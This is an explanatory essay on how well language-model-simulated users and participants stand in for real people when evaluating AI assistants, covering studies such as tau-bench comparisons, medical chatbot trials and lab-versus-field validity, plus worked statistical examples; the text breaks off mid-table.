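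Tau-bench's simulated customers work in much the same way. One is instructed to exchange a keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, the customer should prefer to exchange only the thermostat. The instructions also give the customer a name and a detail-oriented personality.

Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewPlayground*, built more elaborate people to test AI interviewers, which are programs that conduct research interviews. Each simulated participant has a short description, such as age and ethnicity, and a low, medium or high level of six traits:

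- knowledge of the topic
- understanding of the questions
- ability to reflect on oneself
- memory
- talkativeness
- willingness to share sensitive information

A language model writes 200 memories for each participant, only six of them about the interview topic. When the interviewer asks a question, software retrieves the five memories that seem closest to it, with random errors that depend on how good the participant's memory is. The model then answers using these memories. The interview ends after 30 minutes, which the software estimates partly from the number of syllables in each answer.

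Researchers use language models in place of human participants in two roles. The model can be a conversation partner, which writes the user's messages, or a judge, which rates the finished conversation on qualities such as the assistant's efficiency. A model that imitates people well in one role may do badly in the other.

### Politer and better informed than people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced tau-bench's simulated customers with 451 people in the United States. Three people attempted each of 165 tasks, which involved airline bookings or online shopping. Zhou and colleagues then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. The assistant was always GPT-5.2, so any difference in the results came from the customers.

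In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, a person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person needed eight. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. About 15% of people's messages contained a polite word such as "please", compared with 49% of GPT-4o's.

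People and models also responded differently to mistakes. When the assistant found the wrong flight booking, one person replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it, while GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right booking.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the assistant in an "easy mode". The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but lower with the four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to those models' difficulty in following the role's instructions rather than to greater realism.

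The true difference may be larger. Zhou and colleagues kept only the human conversations in which, according to GPT-5, the person had played the role well and answered the survey carefully. In a sample of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, including six that a researcher would have kept. This filter may have removed some of the tersest or least cooperative people along with the careless ones.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) had reported similar politeness a few months earlier, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The simulated customers used polite words in 39% of messages, twice as often as people, and asked about twice as many questions. But their messages were about as long as people's, so not every difference appears in every study.

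Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the assistant alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. In the conversations with people, the user usually caused the failure, for example by misunderstanding something or carrying out only part of the instructions. A developer who read only the simulated failures would learn a lot about the assistant's own mistakes but less about the misunderstandings it needs to handle.

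Users who explain themselves too well can also distort a comparison between two assistants. Suppose that in the invented storeroom, half of the real participants' instructions fit several objects. Both assistants succeed in 90% of the rounds with clear instructions. With unclear ones, Assistant A succeeds 30% of the time and Assistant B, which asks a question, 70% of the time. This gives the familiar overall rates of 60% and 80%. Now suppose that simulated users describe objects more fully, so that only a fifth of their instructions are unclear:

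- A succeeds in 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78% of rounds.
- B succeeds in 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86% of rounds.

Both assistants look better than they are, but the gain from asking questions falls from 20 points to 8. A company that requires a gain of at least 10 points would reject B, although B would have met that standard with people.

### An index of resemblance

To compare the 31 models, Zhou and colleagues created the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four of them describe behaviour and come from counts of features such as polite words or expressions of doubt. For each feature, the similarity is

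`2 × smaller rate / (model's rate + people's rate) × 100`

For GPT-4o's politeness, this is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. The fifth score compares how often the assistant succeeds with the model and with people, on groups of tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the model's ratings of the assistant with people's.

DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-source model, had the highest index. The right-hand column shows how closely separate groups of people resembled each other, which is a more realistic standard than 100.

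| Score | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Style, such as politeness and message length | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| How much information they give, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Doubt, questions and objections | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| The assistant's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the assistant | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

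The gap is largest in style and much smaller in the assistant's success rate, so whether an index of 76 is good enough depends on what the researcher wants to know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of the lowest indexes, 60.3, but predicted the assistant's success rate as well as other people did. A researcher might reasonably choose it over DeepSeek-V3.1 to estimate only that rate, but not to study how customers express frustration.

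The formula can also make a small difference in a rare behaviour look large. On one set of tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, so the formula gives a similarity of zero on this feature.

More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. OpenAI's models improved from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro only 61.7. Developers train these models to be helpful assistants, which may prepare them poorly for playing an impatient customer.

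An obvious remedy is to tell the model to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, raise objections, and show frustration after mistakes.

| Share of messages with | People | Usual prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite words | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
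| Emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |

The new prompt made the model less polite, as intended, but the model then expressed uncertainty twice as often as people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its average error in predicting the assistant's success rate rose from 18 points to 29. This result comes from one prompt and one model, and Zhou and colleagues do not rule out that better prompts could help. But it shows that researchers should measure the effect of such a prompt before relying on it.

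### When a model also gives the marks

Zhou and colleagues asked people to rate the assistant after each conversation, then had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. On a three-point scale for how human the assistant seemed, GPT-5.1's average rating was 1.11 points higher than people's, more than half the scale's range. GPT-5.1 also rated the assistant's overall performance higher than people did, but rated task completion slightly lower. Subtracting a fixed amount from all of its ratings would therefore move the task-completion ratings further from people's.

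Users also often disagreed with tau-bench's automatic test of the final database. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the test to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be failed or only partly successful.

This does not prove that the users were right, since a satisfied customer may not notice that the assistant ordered the wrong lamp. But tau-bench may also reject a solution that would have suited the customer just as well, and its tasks and scoring have known errors. When users said that the company's rules had prevented the assistant from helping, the test counted the conversation as a success 81% of the time. The assistant may have been right to refuse, but the customer still left without what they wanted.

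A judge that reads only the transcript can also miss what the user kept private. In their interview studies, Ivey and colleagues found that people who disliked a question about a sensitive subject often said nothing at the time and complained in the survey afterwards. Simulated participants tended to object during the interview, saying things like "I don't really want to get into it". The interviewer then moved on, so the simulated interviews took a different course from the real ones.

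### Which people does the model resemble?

Seshadri and colleagues studied an assistant that helped customers of an online shop. They first ran each of tau-bench's shopping tasks five times, with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant. They then chose three tasks at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. Finally, they recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each attempted four of the 18 tasks.

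The assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants. This is fairly close to 50%, but only because larger errors partly cancelled out. With people, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in the simulation. The average difference across the six levels was 15.1 points.

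Simulated customers thus seem to have made the hardest tasks harder and some moderate ones easier. Chance may explain part of the first result. An assistant that can complete a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Choosing tasks that the assistant failed five times therefore selects some that it failed by chance, and it would probably do better on these at the next attempt with any customer, simulated or human. With only three tasks at each level, one unusual task can also change the result considerably.

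The evidence for differences between groups of people is stronger. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English, but only 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The difference between the dialects remained significant after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But because race and dialect always went together in this sample, the study cannot show how much of the difference came from the wording of people's messages. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

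No single simulated customer could have matched both American groups. One that gave the assistant a 50% success rate would have been almost exactly right for the first group but more than 10 points too high for the second. An average over a mixed sample would hide this difference.

Seshadri and colleagues tried to make the simulated customers resemble particular groups. Giving the model an Indian name and saying that it came from Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but doing the same with a Kenyan name and Nairobi increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. Telling the model to be less polite helped for some groups and hurt for others. Each task again had only five simulated runs, so these changes are also somewhat uncertain, but they give little reason to expect a label in a prompt to produce a realistic Kenyan customer.

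The choice of model to play the customer also affected the results. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Someone comparing assistants tested with different simulated customers could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the assistant.

### Medical advice that gets lost

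Unlike Tau-bench's customers, who know what they want, people who ask a chatbot about a headache may not know which symptoms matter, so the chatbot has to find out. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,298 people in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and choose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

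Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other source, such as an internet search. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patient talked to the same three models until it was ready to answer both questions.

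| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients with a model's help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a model's help | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People with a model's help were significantly worse at naming conditions than the control group, and no better at choosing what to do.

The models almost always named a relevant condition when they had the whole scenario, but in conversations with people they mentioned one only 66% to 73% of the time. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the person's first message left out important information. Even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, many people did not include it in their final answer. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct, so people had to choose among them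 without the knowledge to tell which were right.

The simulated patients captured some of this. Their success rate in naming conditions was about 34 points lower than that of the models alone, which is more than half of the drop seen with people. A developer would have learned more from testing with simulated patients than from giving the models the complete scenarios.

However, the simulated patients' results did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. Bean and colleagues used regression to test whether people did better on the scenarios where simulated patients did better. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point improvement with simulated patients went with a 10-point improvement with people. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for the three models. Each slope is based on only ten scenarios, so a weak relation remains possible, but the estimates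 are precise enough to rule out a slope of 1.

The simulated patients also varied much less than real participants given the same scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

Bean and colleagues collected the human data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Current models have more medical knowledge and may be better at getting users to supply missing symptoms, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether such improvements will benefit users. Their participants were also playing a role. Someone with a real headache doesn't have to remember the symptoms from a page of text, but may be too frightened to describe them well. The human scores are therefore an uncertain estimate of how real patients would do. The role-playing matters less for the comparison with simulated patients,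 which used the same scenarios.

### Where simulated people did well

The most favourable evidence about conversations comes from Ivey and colleagues. They tested five AI interviewers on three topics: obesity, Asian American identity and the use of AI in office work. They ran each of the 15 resulting studies with 30 real participants and again with simulated ones. Across 12 measures, the correlation between the real and simulated results averaged 0.86.

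Although 450 people took part, each correlation is based on 15 pairs of studies, so some are rather uncertain. The correlation was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.91) for the amount of relevant material participants provided and 0.60 (0.13 to 0.85) for their comfort.

Some of the highest correlations concern the interviewer's own habits, with 1.00 (rounded) for supportive remarks and 0.98 for leading questions. These are less surprising than they look, since a program that tends to ask leading questions will probably ask them of anyone. The correlation of 0.95 for how many of the planned topics participants covered is more impressive, because it depends on what the participants said. The simulation also reproduced some specific problems. One interviewer kept repeating itself. A real participant complained, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question", and a simulated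 participant made almost the same complaint.

Ivey and colleagues finished designing the simulation before comparing it with the human results, except that they set the mix of traits, such as how many participants were talkative, from data on the real participants. Researchers with a new topic would have to estimate this mix another way, and the correlations might then be lower. The simulation also left out hostile participants. Even so, the study gives good reason to use the simulation to choose between interviewers on these three topics, and to find some of their faults before they interview real people.

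Language models can also predict the results of experiments in which people read something and answer questions. Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, collected 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 the materials from each experiment and descriptions of fictional participants, including their age, education and politics. They calculated each effect by comparing the simulated answers between conditions, as they would with real answers.

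An earlier version of the work, described by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues in *AI Forecasting*, covered 476 effects and reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the real effects. The predictions were at least as good as those of human forecasters. GPT-4 also did well on unpublished studies, so it cannot simply have remembered the results.

The predicted effect sizes were less accurate. According to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, GPT-4 overestimated the effects by a factor of about two, as human forecasters also did. Its predictions were much less accurate for 15 large studies that used field experiments. The correlation can be high despite such errors. If three messages change opinions by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is twice the true value.

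Better training may help models predict human answers. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on individual answers from 210 past experiments, which improved the models' predictions for unseen studies. Researchers can also use simulated answers to supplement human data instead of replacing them, which is the main subject of *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*.

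### An election with 20,000 simulated voters

On the day of the 2010 US midterm elections, researchers showed some Facebook users a reminder to vote, and others the same reminder with the faces of friends who had already voted. *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over* (Kwok, 2025) describes how Sadegh Shirani and Mohsen Bayati of Stanford repeated this experiment with 20,000 simulated people. They took ages, jobs and other details from US census data, placed the simulated people at random in a real network of Twitter users, and had a language model fill in their interests and politics. On each of the 30 simulated days before the election, the simulated people read posts and could write their own, follow others or change their minds about voting.

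In the simulation, as in the original experiment, the message with friends' faces raised turnout and the plain reminder made little difference. But the increase from the message with faces was 3.9% in the simulation, compared with about 0.4% in reality.

Shirani suggests that the simulated voters paid full attention to what they saw, while a real person may read the message and then forget it on seeing a post about football. In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) note that the simulated voters also began seeing messages a month before the election, whereas Facebook showed its message only on election day. This longer exposure may explain part of the simulation's larger effect.

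The simulation overestimated some effects and underestimated others, so dividing every result by ten would not correct it. The message also affected people who had not seen it but whose friends had, and this indirect effect was much smaller in the simulation than in the original experiment. Real friends and spouses talk to each other away from the screen, which the simulated voters could not do. A campaign could use the simulation to decide which message to test first, but not to estimate how many votes either would bring.

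### Why the results differ

Some of these studies concern averages and others concern individuals, and a simulation can predict one well and the other poorly. Suppose 70% of the workers in a real storeroom would answer Assistant B's question and 30% would ignore it. A simulation in which a random 70% of workers answer gets the share right, but it matches a randomly chosen worker only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A simulation in which everybody answers would match 70% of the workers but wrongly predict that nobody ignores the assistant.

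The second kind of simulation resembles Bean and colleagues' patients, who nearly all made the same choice. Too little variation is a common complaint. Jacy Anthis points out in Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* (2025) that language models often give less varied answers than people do.

Language models still have difficulty predicting how individuals will respond. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* reports a study in which 27 models predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to social media posts. The models were right 70.7% of the time, but always guessing the most common reactions would have been right about 79.3% of the time. In a simpler test with only likes and dislikes, the best models did better than chance after an adjustment for how common likes were. Giving the models more information about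 each person hardly helped. Gupta's (2026) *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* reports that "digital twins", which are simulations of particular people, do not yet reproduce those people's views.

The studies also differ in whether they test a ranking or a level. *Inteligencia artificial y encuestas electorales* (La Nueva España, 2026) reports that GPT-4's predictions of survey experiments were about twice too large, but that it could usually tell which of several persuasive messages would work better. Ivey and colleagues likewise tested mainly whether the interviewers that did better in simulation also did better with people. Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues found errors in the level of success. Each team gave its human participants only one assistant, so neither study shows whether simulated customers would have ranked several assistants correctly.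 The ranking stays the same if simulated customers add about 14 points to every assistant's score, but it may change if they give the largest boost to assistants that cope badly with short, incomplete messages.

Finally, an odd message from a simulated person can change the rest of a conversation, whereas in a survey experiment everyone in the same condition reads the same text, whatever they answer. If 5% of a simulated user's messages are ones no person would have written, and these lapses are independent, a conversation with eight messages from that user has about a 34% chance of containing at least one lapse. A single overly complete message near the beginning may also give the assistant everything it would otherwise have had to ask for.

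InterviewPlayground did well even though its interviews could last half an hour. But Ivey and colleagues averaged each result over 30 participants, and an interviewer that repeats its questions will annoy almost anyone. A patient who forgets to mention a stiff neck has only one conversation, and its outcome may depend on whether the chatbot asks about that symptom.

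## Which claims need field evidence and how to get it

Replacing simulated people with real ones removes only one artificial feature of an experiment. Participants in a laboratory still know that researchers are watching them, and they go home when the session ends. For almost twenty years, economists have argued about how much these conditions matter, although their dispute began with experiments on generosity rather than AI.

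### Card dealers in the laboratory and at the market

In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) named five influences on behaviour, besides financial calculation, that may differ between the laboratory and the outside world: moral concerns, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes.

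Their main example is a set of experiments that List ran with dealers in sports cards. In the laboratory, a buyer offered a price and the dealer then chose how good a card to hand over. The dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, though the rules did not oblige them to. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. When the dealers thought nobody could check a card's quality, or did not expect to see the buyer again, they gave hardly any better cards to buyers who offered more.

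Levitt and List think scrutiny explains much of this. They also cite an experiment in which people received $10 and could give some of it away. Under normal conditions, 22 of 48 people (46%) gave at least $3. When the experimenter could not tell who had given what, 12 of 77 (16%) did. Levitt and List note that data from two other teams cast doubt on this result.

Experimenters also cannot fully control what a task means to the people doing it. When researchers ran the same games in 15 small-scale communities, the Orma saw that one game resembled the *harambee*, their custom of collecting money for a school or a road, and gave generously. Participants in the invented storeroom could likewise think Assistant B's question is a test of their attention and answer it more carefully than a warehouse worker would.

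### Camerer's reply

*The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015) summarises the economist Colin Camerer's 2010 reply. Camerer argued that the five influences matter less than Levitt and List suggest, and that experimenters can change most of them to imitate a particular setting. He knew of no evidence that experiments designed this way lack external validity. He also distinguished a policy view, which needs results that hold in a target setting, from a science view, which looks for general principles. He considered it irrelevant to the science view whether a laboratory result carries over to the field.

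Kessler and Vesterlund reject that last step, because a principle that holds only in the laboratory is not general. But they think most experiments are meant to show only the direction of an effect, and they find little disagreement about whether the direction generalises. Levitt and List themselves wrote that the direction of laboratory findings is likely to generalise even when the size does not.

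The difference becomes clearer if we write an outcome as depending on all its causes:

`Y = f(X1, X2, …, XN)`

Here `X1` is the treatment, `Y` is the outcome, and the other `X`s are everything else that affects `Y`. The size of an effect carries over in general only if the effect of `X1` doesn't depend on the other `X`s and each additional unit of `X1` has the same effect. The direction carries over if more of `X1` always moves `Y` the same way, whatever the values of the other `X`s.

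The weaker condition would still fail in a storeroom where too few people could answer Assistant B's questions. But the company can check the direction of the effect with much less data than it would need to estimate its size.

List has since defended the laboratory against people who concluded from such results that it was obsolete. In *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026), he compares four kinds of experiment, which differ in who takes part, where they do it and whether they know about it:

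| Kind of experiment | What it would be for the storeroom |
|---|---|
| Laboratory | students direct the assistant on a screen |
| Artefactual field experiment | storeroom workers do the same task on a screen |
| Framed field experiment | workers use the assistant in their own storeroom and know that it is a study |
| Natural field experiment | workers use it in their ordinary work without knowing that there is a study |

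List argues that the four kinds of experiment estimate different quantities. If asking adds 20 points on the screen and 5 in the storeroom, both estimates may be correct, so a smaller field effect is not necessarily a failed replication. But the company has to decide about its own storeroom, and the four estimates are not equally relevant to that decision.

### What 217 comparisons found

*Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, by Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), compared laboratory and field results on topics from aggression to memory and found considerable agreement. Gregory Mitchell's *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012) repeated and extended the comparison, using 217 pairs of laboratory and field effects from 82 meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies.

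In 30 of the 217 pairs (about 14%), the field effect had the opposite sign from the laboratory effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. Most of these reversals came from social psychology. Laboratory results from industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, predicted field results best. Within that discipline, predictions were worse for some topics, such as performance evaluations, according to the British Psychological Society.

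Large laboratory effects predicted field effects better than small ones did. This partly explains the 30 reversals, since a small change can flip the sign of an effect close to zero, and some may have flipped by chance. But each pair compares averages over several studies, and a single experiment, such as the one in the invented storeroom, is a less certain starting point than a meta-analysis.

The 86% that kept their sign are therefore encouraging for claims about direction, but they do not mean that asking questions has an 86% chance of helping in a warehouse. None of the topics was communication with an AI assistant, and Mitchell advised researchers to judge external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting" rather than in such broad terms.

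### AI assistance in real work

Customer support is one of the clearer cases in which field results resembled those of an earlier experiment. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI system to suggest replies during text chats. Agents with the system resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little. The earlier experiment, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023), gave 453 professionals short writing tasks online. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and wrote better texts, and weaker writers benefited most.

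The two studies agree on the direction of the effect and on who gains, but not on the size of the effect. Their tasks and measures differed, so the sizes shouldn't be expected to match. The studies may agree as much as they do partly because support agents answer one written request after another at a screen, which is fairly similar to an online experiment.

The results from software development are less reassuring. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write a small web server from scratch, and those with an AI assistant finished 55.8% faster. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they had known for years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed.

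The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. A study that relied on their estimates would have concluded that AI sped them up, when it slowed them down. The trial does not show that AI slows programmers in general, because developers who know a project well have less to gain from an assistant that doesn't. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the web server was a new project, so no programmer had prior knowledge of it.

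METR's follow-up, published in 2026, suggests that such a finding can quickly become outdated. Developers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. Many developers also kept tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the trial underestimated its benefit. METR thought AI had probably become more helpful since the first trial, but considered the new data too unreliable to show by how much.

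The last case involves physical work. On a test of practical virology questions published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own areas. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled a method for making viruses.

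Only 5.2% of the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group. Access to a model that answers better than experts evidently did not make beginners competent in the laboratory. Only nine people across the two groups completed the sequence, too few for a useful comparison between them. The group with language models did better on four of the five separate tasks, and a combined analysis estimated that it was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models could have somewhat reduced success or considerably increased it. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

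### What to look for in the field

Each simplification in the invented storeroom calls for different evidence:

| Dimension | What simulation alone can show | Field evidence needed | What would count as a failed transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | the assistant understands the listed words | requests in workers' own words | it often misunderstands nicknames and half-sentences |
| Objects | it chooses correctly among known objects | requests for new, missing and oddly grouped goods | it brings a listed object when the person wanted an unlisted one |
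| History | it uses events that the software has recorded | repeated use by the same people | it does no better than guessing when told "like last time" |
| Stakes | people can understand and answer its questions | choices with real costs for the people making them | workers answer evasively, or check so much that asking adds nothing |
| Goals | how it scores for each listed aim and weight | what all the affected people want, including those outside the conversation | the score rises but people affected have good reason to prefer the old assistant |
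| Norms | it follows the written rules | workers' objections, and whether they keep using it | the deliveries are right but workers switch it off |
| Population | how it does with the people or models tested | separate results for the main groups of real users | an average gain hides a loss for one group |
| Duration | first reactions | months of use, with a comparison group | the gain disappears as people change how they give instructions |

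A company rarely needs evidence for every row of the table. To claim that workers understand the question "the large one or the small one?", it needs to ask some workers, and a few minutes with each may be enough. It needs evidence for nearly every row if it claims that B will save time over a year.

The company should also decide in advance how large a shortfall counts as failure. If it finds a gain of 3 points where it expected 20, it will be tempted to call this a success because the gain is positive. If it has written down that a gain below 5 points is not worth the interruptions, it can't easily change its mind afterwards.

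### Changing one feature at a time

A bridging study runs the same task in a simulated and a more realistic condition to measure the difference. *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich, 2024) is a bridging study of people assembling parts with a robot arm. The researchers wanted to know whether they could collect data in a web browser instead of the laboratory, so they randomly assigned 29 people to work with either the real robot or a simulated copy. Both groups used the same pictures of the finished structure.

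To make the comparison fair, Hümmer and colleagues had to get people to work at the same speed in both conditions. Dragging a part with a mouse was faster than picking it up by hand, so people in the browser would have done a larger share of the work before the robot reached it. The researchers therefore added a traffic light that signaled when participants could take the next part, and set its delays to equalize the speeds. Without it, they could have mistaken an effect of speed for an effect of the simulation.

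They then compared the order in which people placed the parts. In the first task, the sequences fell into three groups:

| Strategy | Real robot | Simulated robot |
|---|---|---|
| front structure first | 7 | 4 |
| rear structure first | 4 | 6 |
| alternating between the two | 2 | 6 |

People in both conditions used all three strategies, and their questionnaire answers did not differ significantly on how safe they felt or how hard they found the work. Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the simulation is a valid way to observe such decisions.

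Hümmer and colleagues found that about 54% of people with the real robot started at the front, compared with 25% in the simulation. With so few people, this 29-point difference could be due to chance, but the true difference could also be as large as 60 points. They acknowledge that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. To support a claim that two conditions give the same result, researchers can use an equivalence test, which requires them to set beforehand the largest difference they will ignore. If about 80% of people succeed in both conditions, ruling out a 10-point difference takes roughly 275 people in each.

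The company could build its bridge from the invented storeroom in several steps. It would compare A and B in each version:

1. Repeat the original experiment on the screen, to make sure that the 20-point gain appears again.
2. Let participants use their own words, and change nothing else.
3. Replace the participants with storeroom workers.
4. Add requests for several objects and for objects that are not on the list.
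5. Move the task to real shelves, with the usual noise.

If the gain falls from 19 points to 8 at the third step, the company knows that something about the workers matters, perhaps how often they know the answer. Going straight from the first version to the last would show the same loss but not which change caused it.

The order of the steps can affect the answer, though. Suppose that letting people use their own words lowers scores by 2 points in a quiet room, and noise lowers them by 3 points with the fixed vocabulary, but the two together lower them by 12 because nobody can make out an unfamiliar nickname over forklift noise. Whichever feature the company adds second will appear to cause most of the drop. The company has to test all four combinations of vocabulary and noise to detect this interaction.

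Such studies can be expensive because they may need many participants. To detect that a gain has fallen from 20 points to 10, the company would need about 670 people in each of four groups, one for each combination of assistant and version. It would need fewer people to measure the 10-point gain in the real storeroom. A bridging study is therefore most useful when the company wants to know why the result changes, or when many later studies will rely on the same simulation.

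### Checking a sample of tasks with real people

Researchers may want to use a simulation for thousands of tasks and check only some of them with people. A simple random sample of the tasks tends to contain mostly ordinary cases. In a stratified sample, researchers instead divide the tasks into kinds and draw some from each.

Suppose the company collects real requests and sorts them into three kinds, then tests Assistant B on 100 of each with real workers:

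| Kind of request | Share of real requests | Success with simulated users | Success with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| fits one object | 60% | 95% | 92% |
| fits several objects | 30% | 80% | 66% |
| not on the list | 10% | 75% | 40% |

The overall rate with workers is 0.6 × 92 + 0.3 × 66 + 0.1 × 40 = 79%, compared with 88.5% in the simulation. The rates need to be weighted because the company deliberately tested more unlisted requests than normally occur. A plain average would give 66%.

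A random sample of 300 requests would have contained only about 30 unlisted ones, so the margin of error for that kind, where the simulation was most wrong, would have been about 18 points instead of 10. The company should choose the kinds of request before it sees the results, using the table of dimensions or any other reason to think the simulation might fail. It can also take extra samples where a mistake would do serious harm.

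Topic can matter as much as difficulty. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced 77% of main effects overall but only 42% in studies of sensitive subjects such as race and gender. A check that left out sensitive subjects would have overstated the models' reliability.

### Correcting a simulated result

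After such a check, researchers often treat the remaining simulated answers as if they came from people. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation and argue that it cannot rule out bias in the final result. In the same analysis of 156 experiments, language models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

A highly accurate simulation can still misestimate the difference between two conditions if its errors favour one of them. Suppose real people succeed in 60% of rounds with Assistant A and 80% with Assistant B. A simulation reproduces every round with B correctly but turns one in ten of A's rounds from a failure into a success. It matches reality in 95% of all rounds, but A now scores 70%, so the simulation shows only half of B's real advantage.

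Statistical calibration uses a small human sample to estimate the error and subtract it. For an average, the simplest version is:

`corrected mean = mean of all simulated results + mean of (human − simulated) on the paired sample`

In symbols, with `N` simulated results and `n` pairs:

`θ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))`

- `θ` is the estimated human average.
- `f(x̃ᵢ)` is the simulated result for a task in the large sample.
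- `yᵢ` is the human result for a task in the small sample.
- `f(xᵢ)` is the simulated result for that same task.

Suppose the company runs 10,000 requests through the simulation, and Assistant B succeeds in 86% of them. It then draws 200 further requests at random and tests each one with both a real worker and a simulated user:

| | Worker's round succeeds | Worker's round fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated round succeeds | 130 | 38 |
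| Simulated round fails | 10 | 22 |

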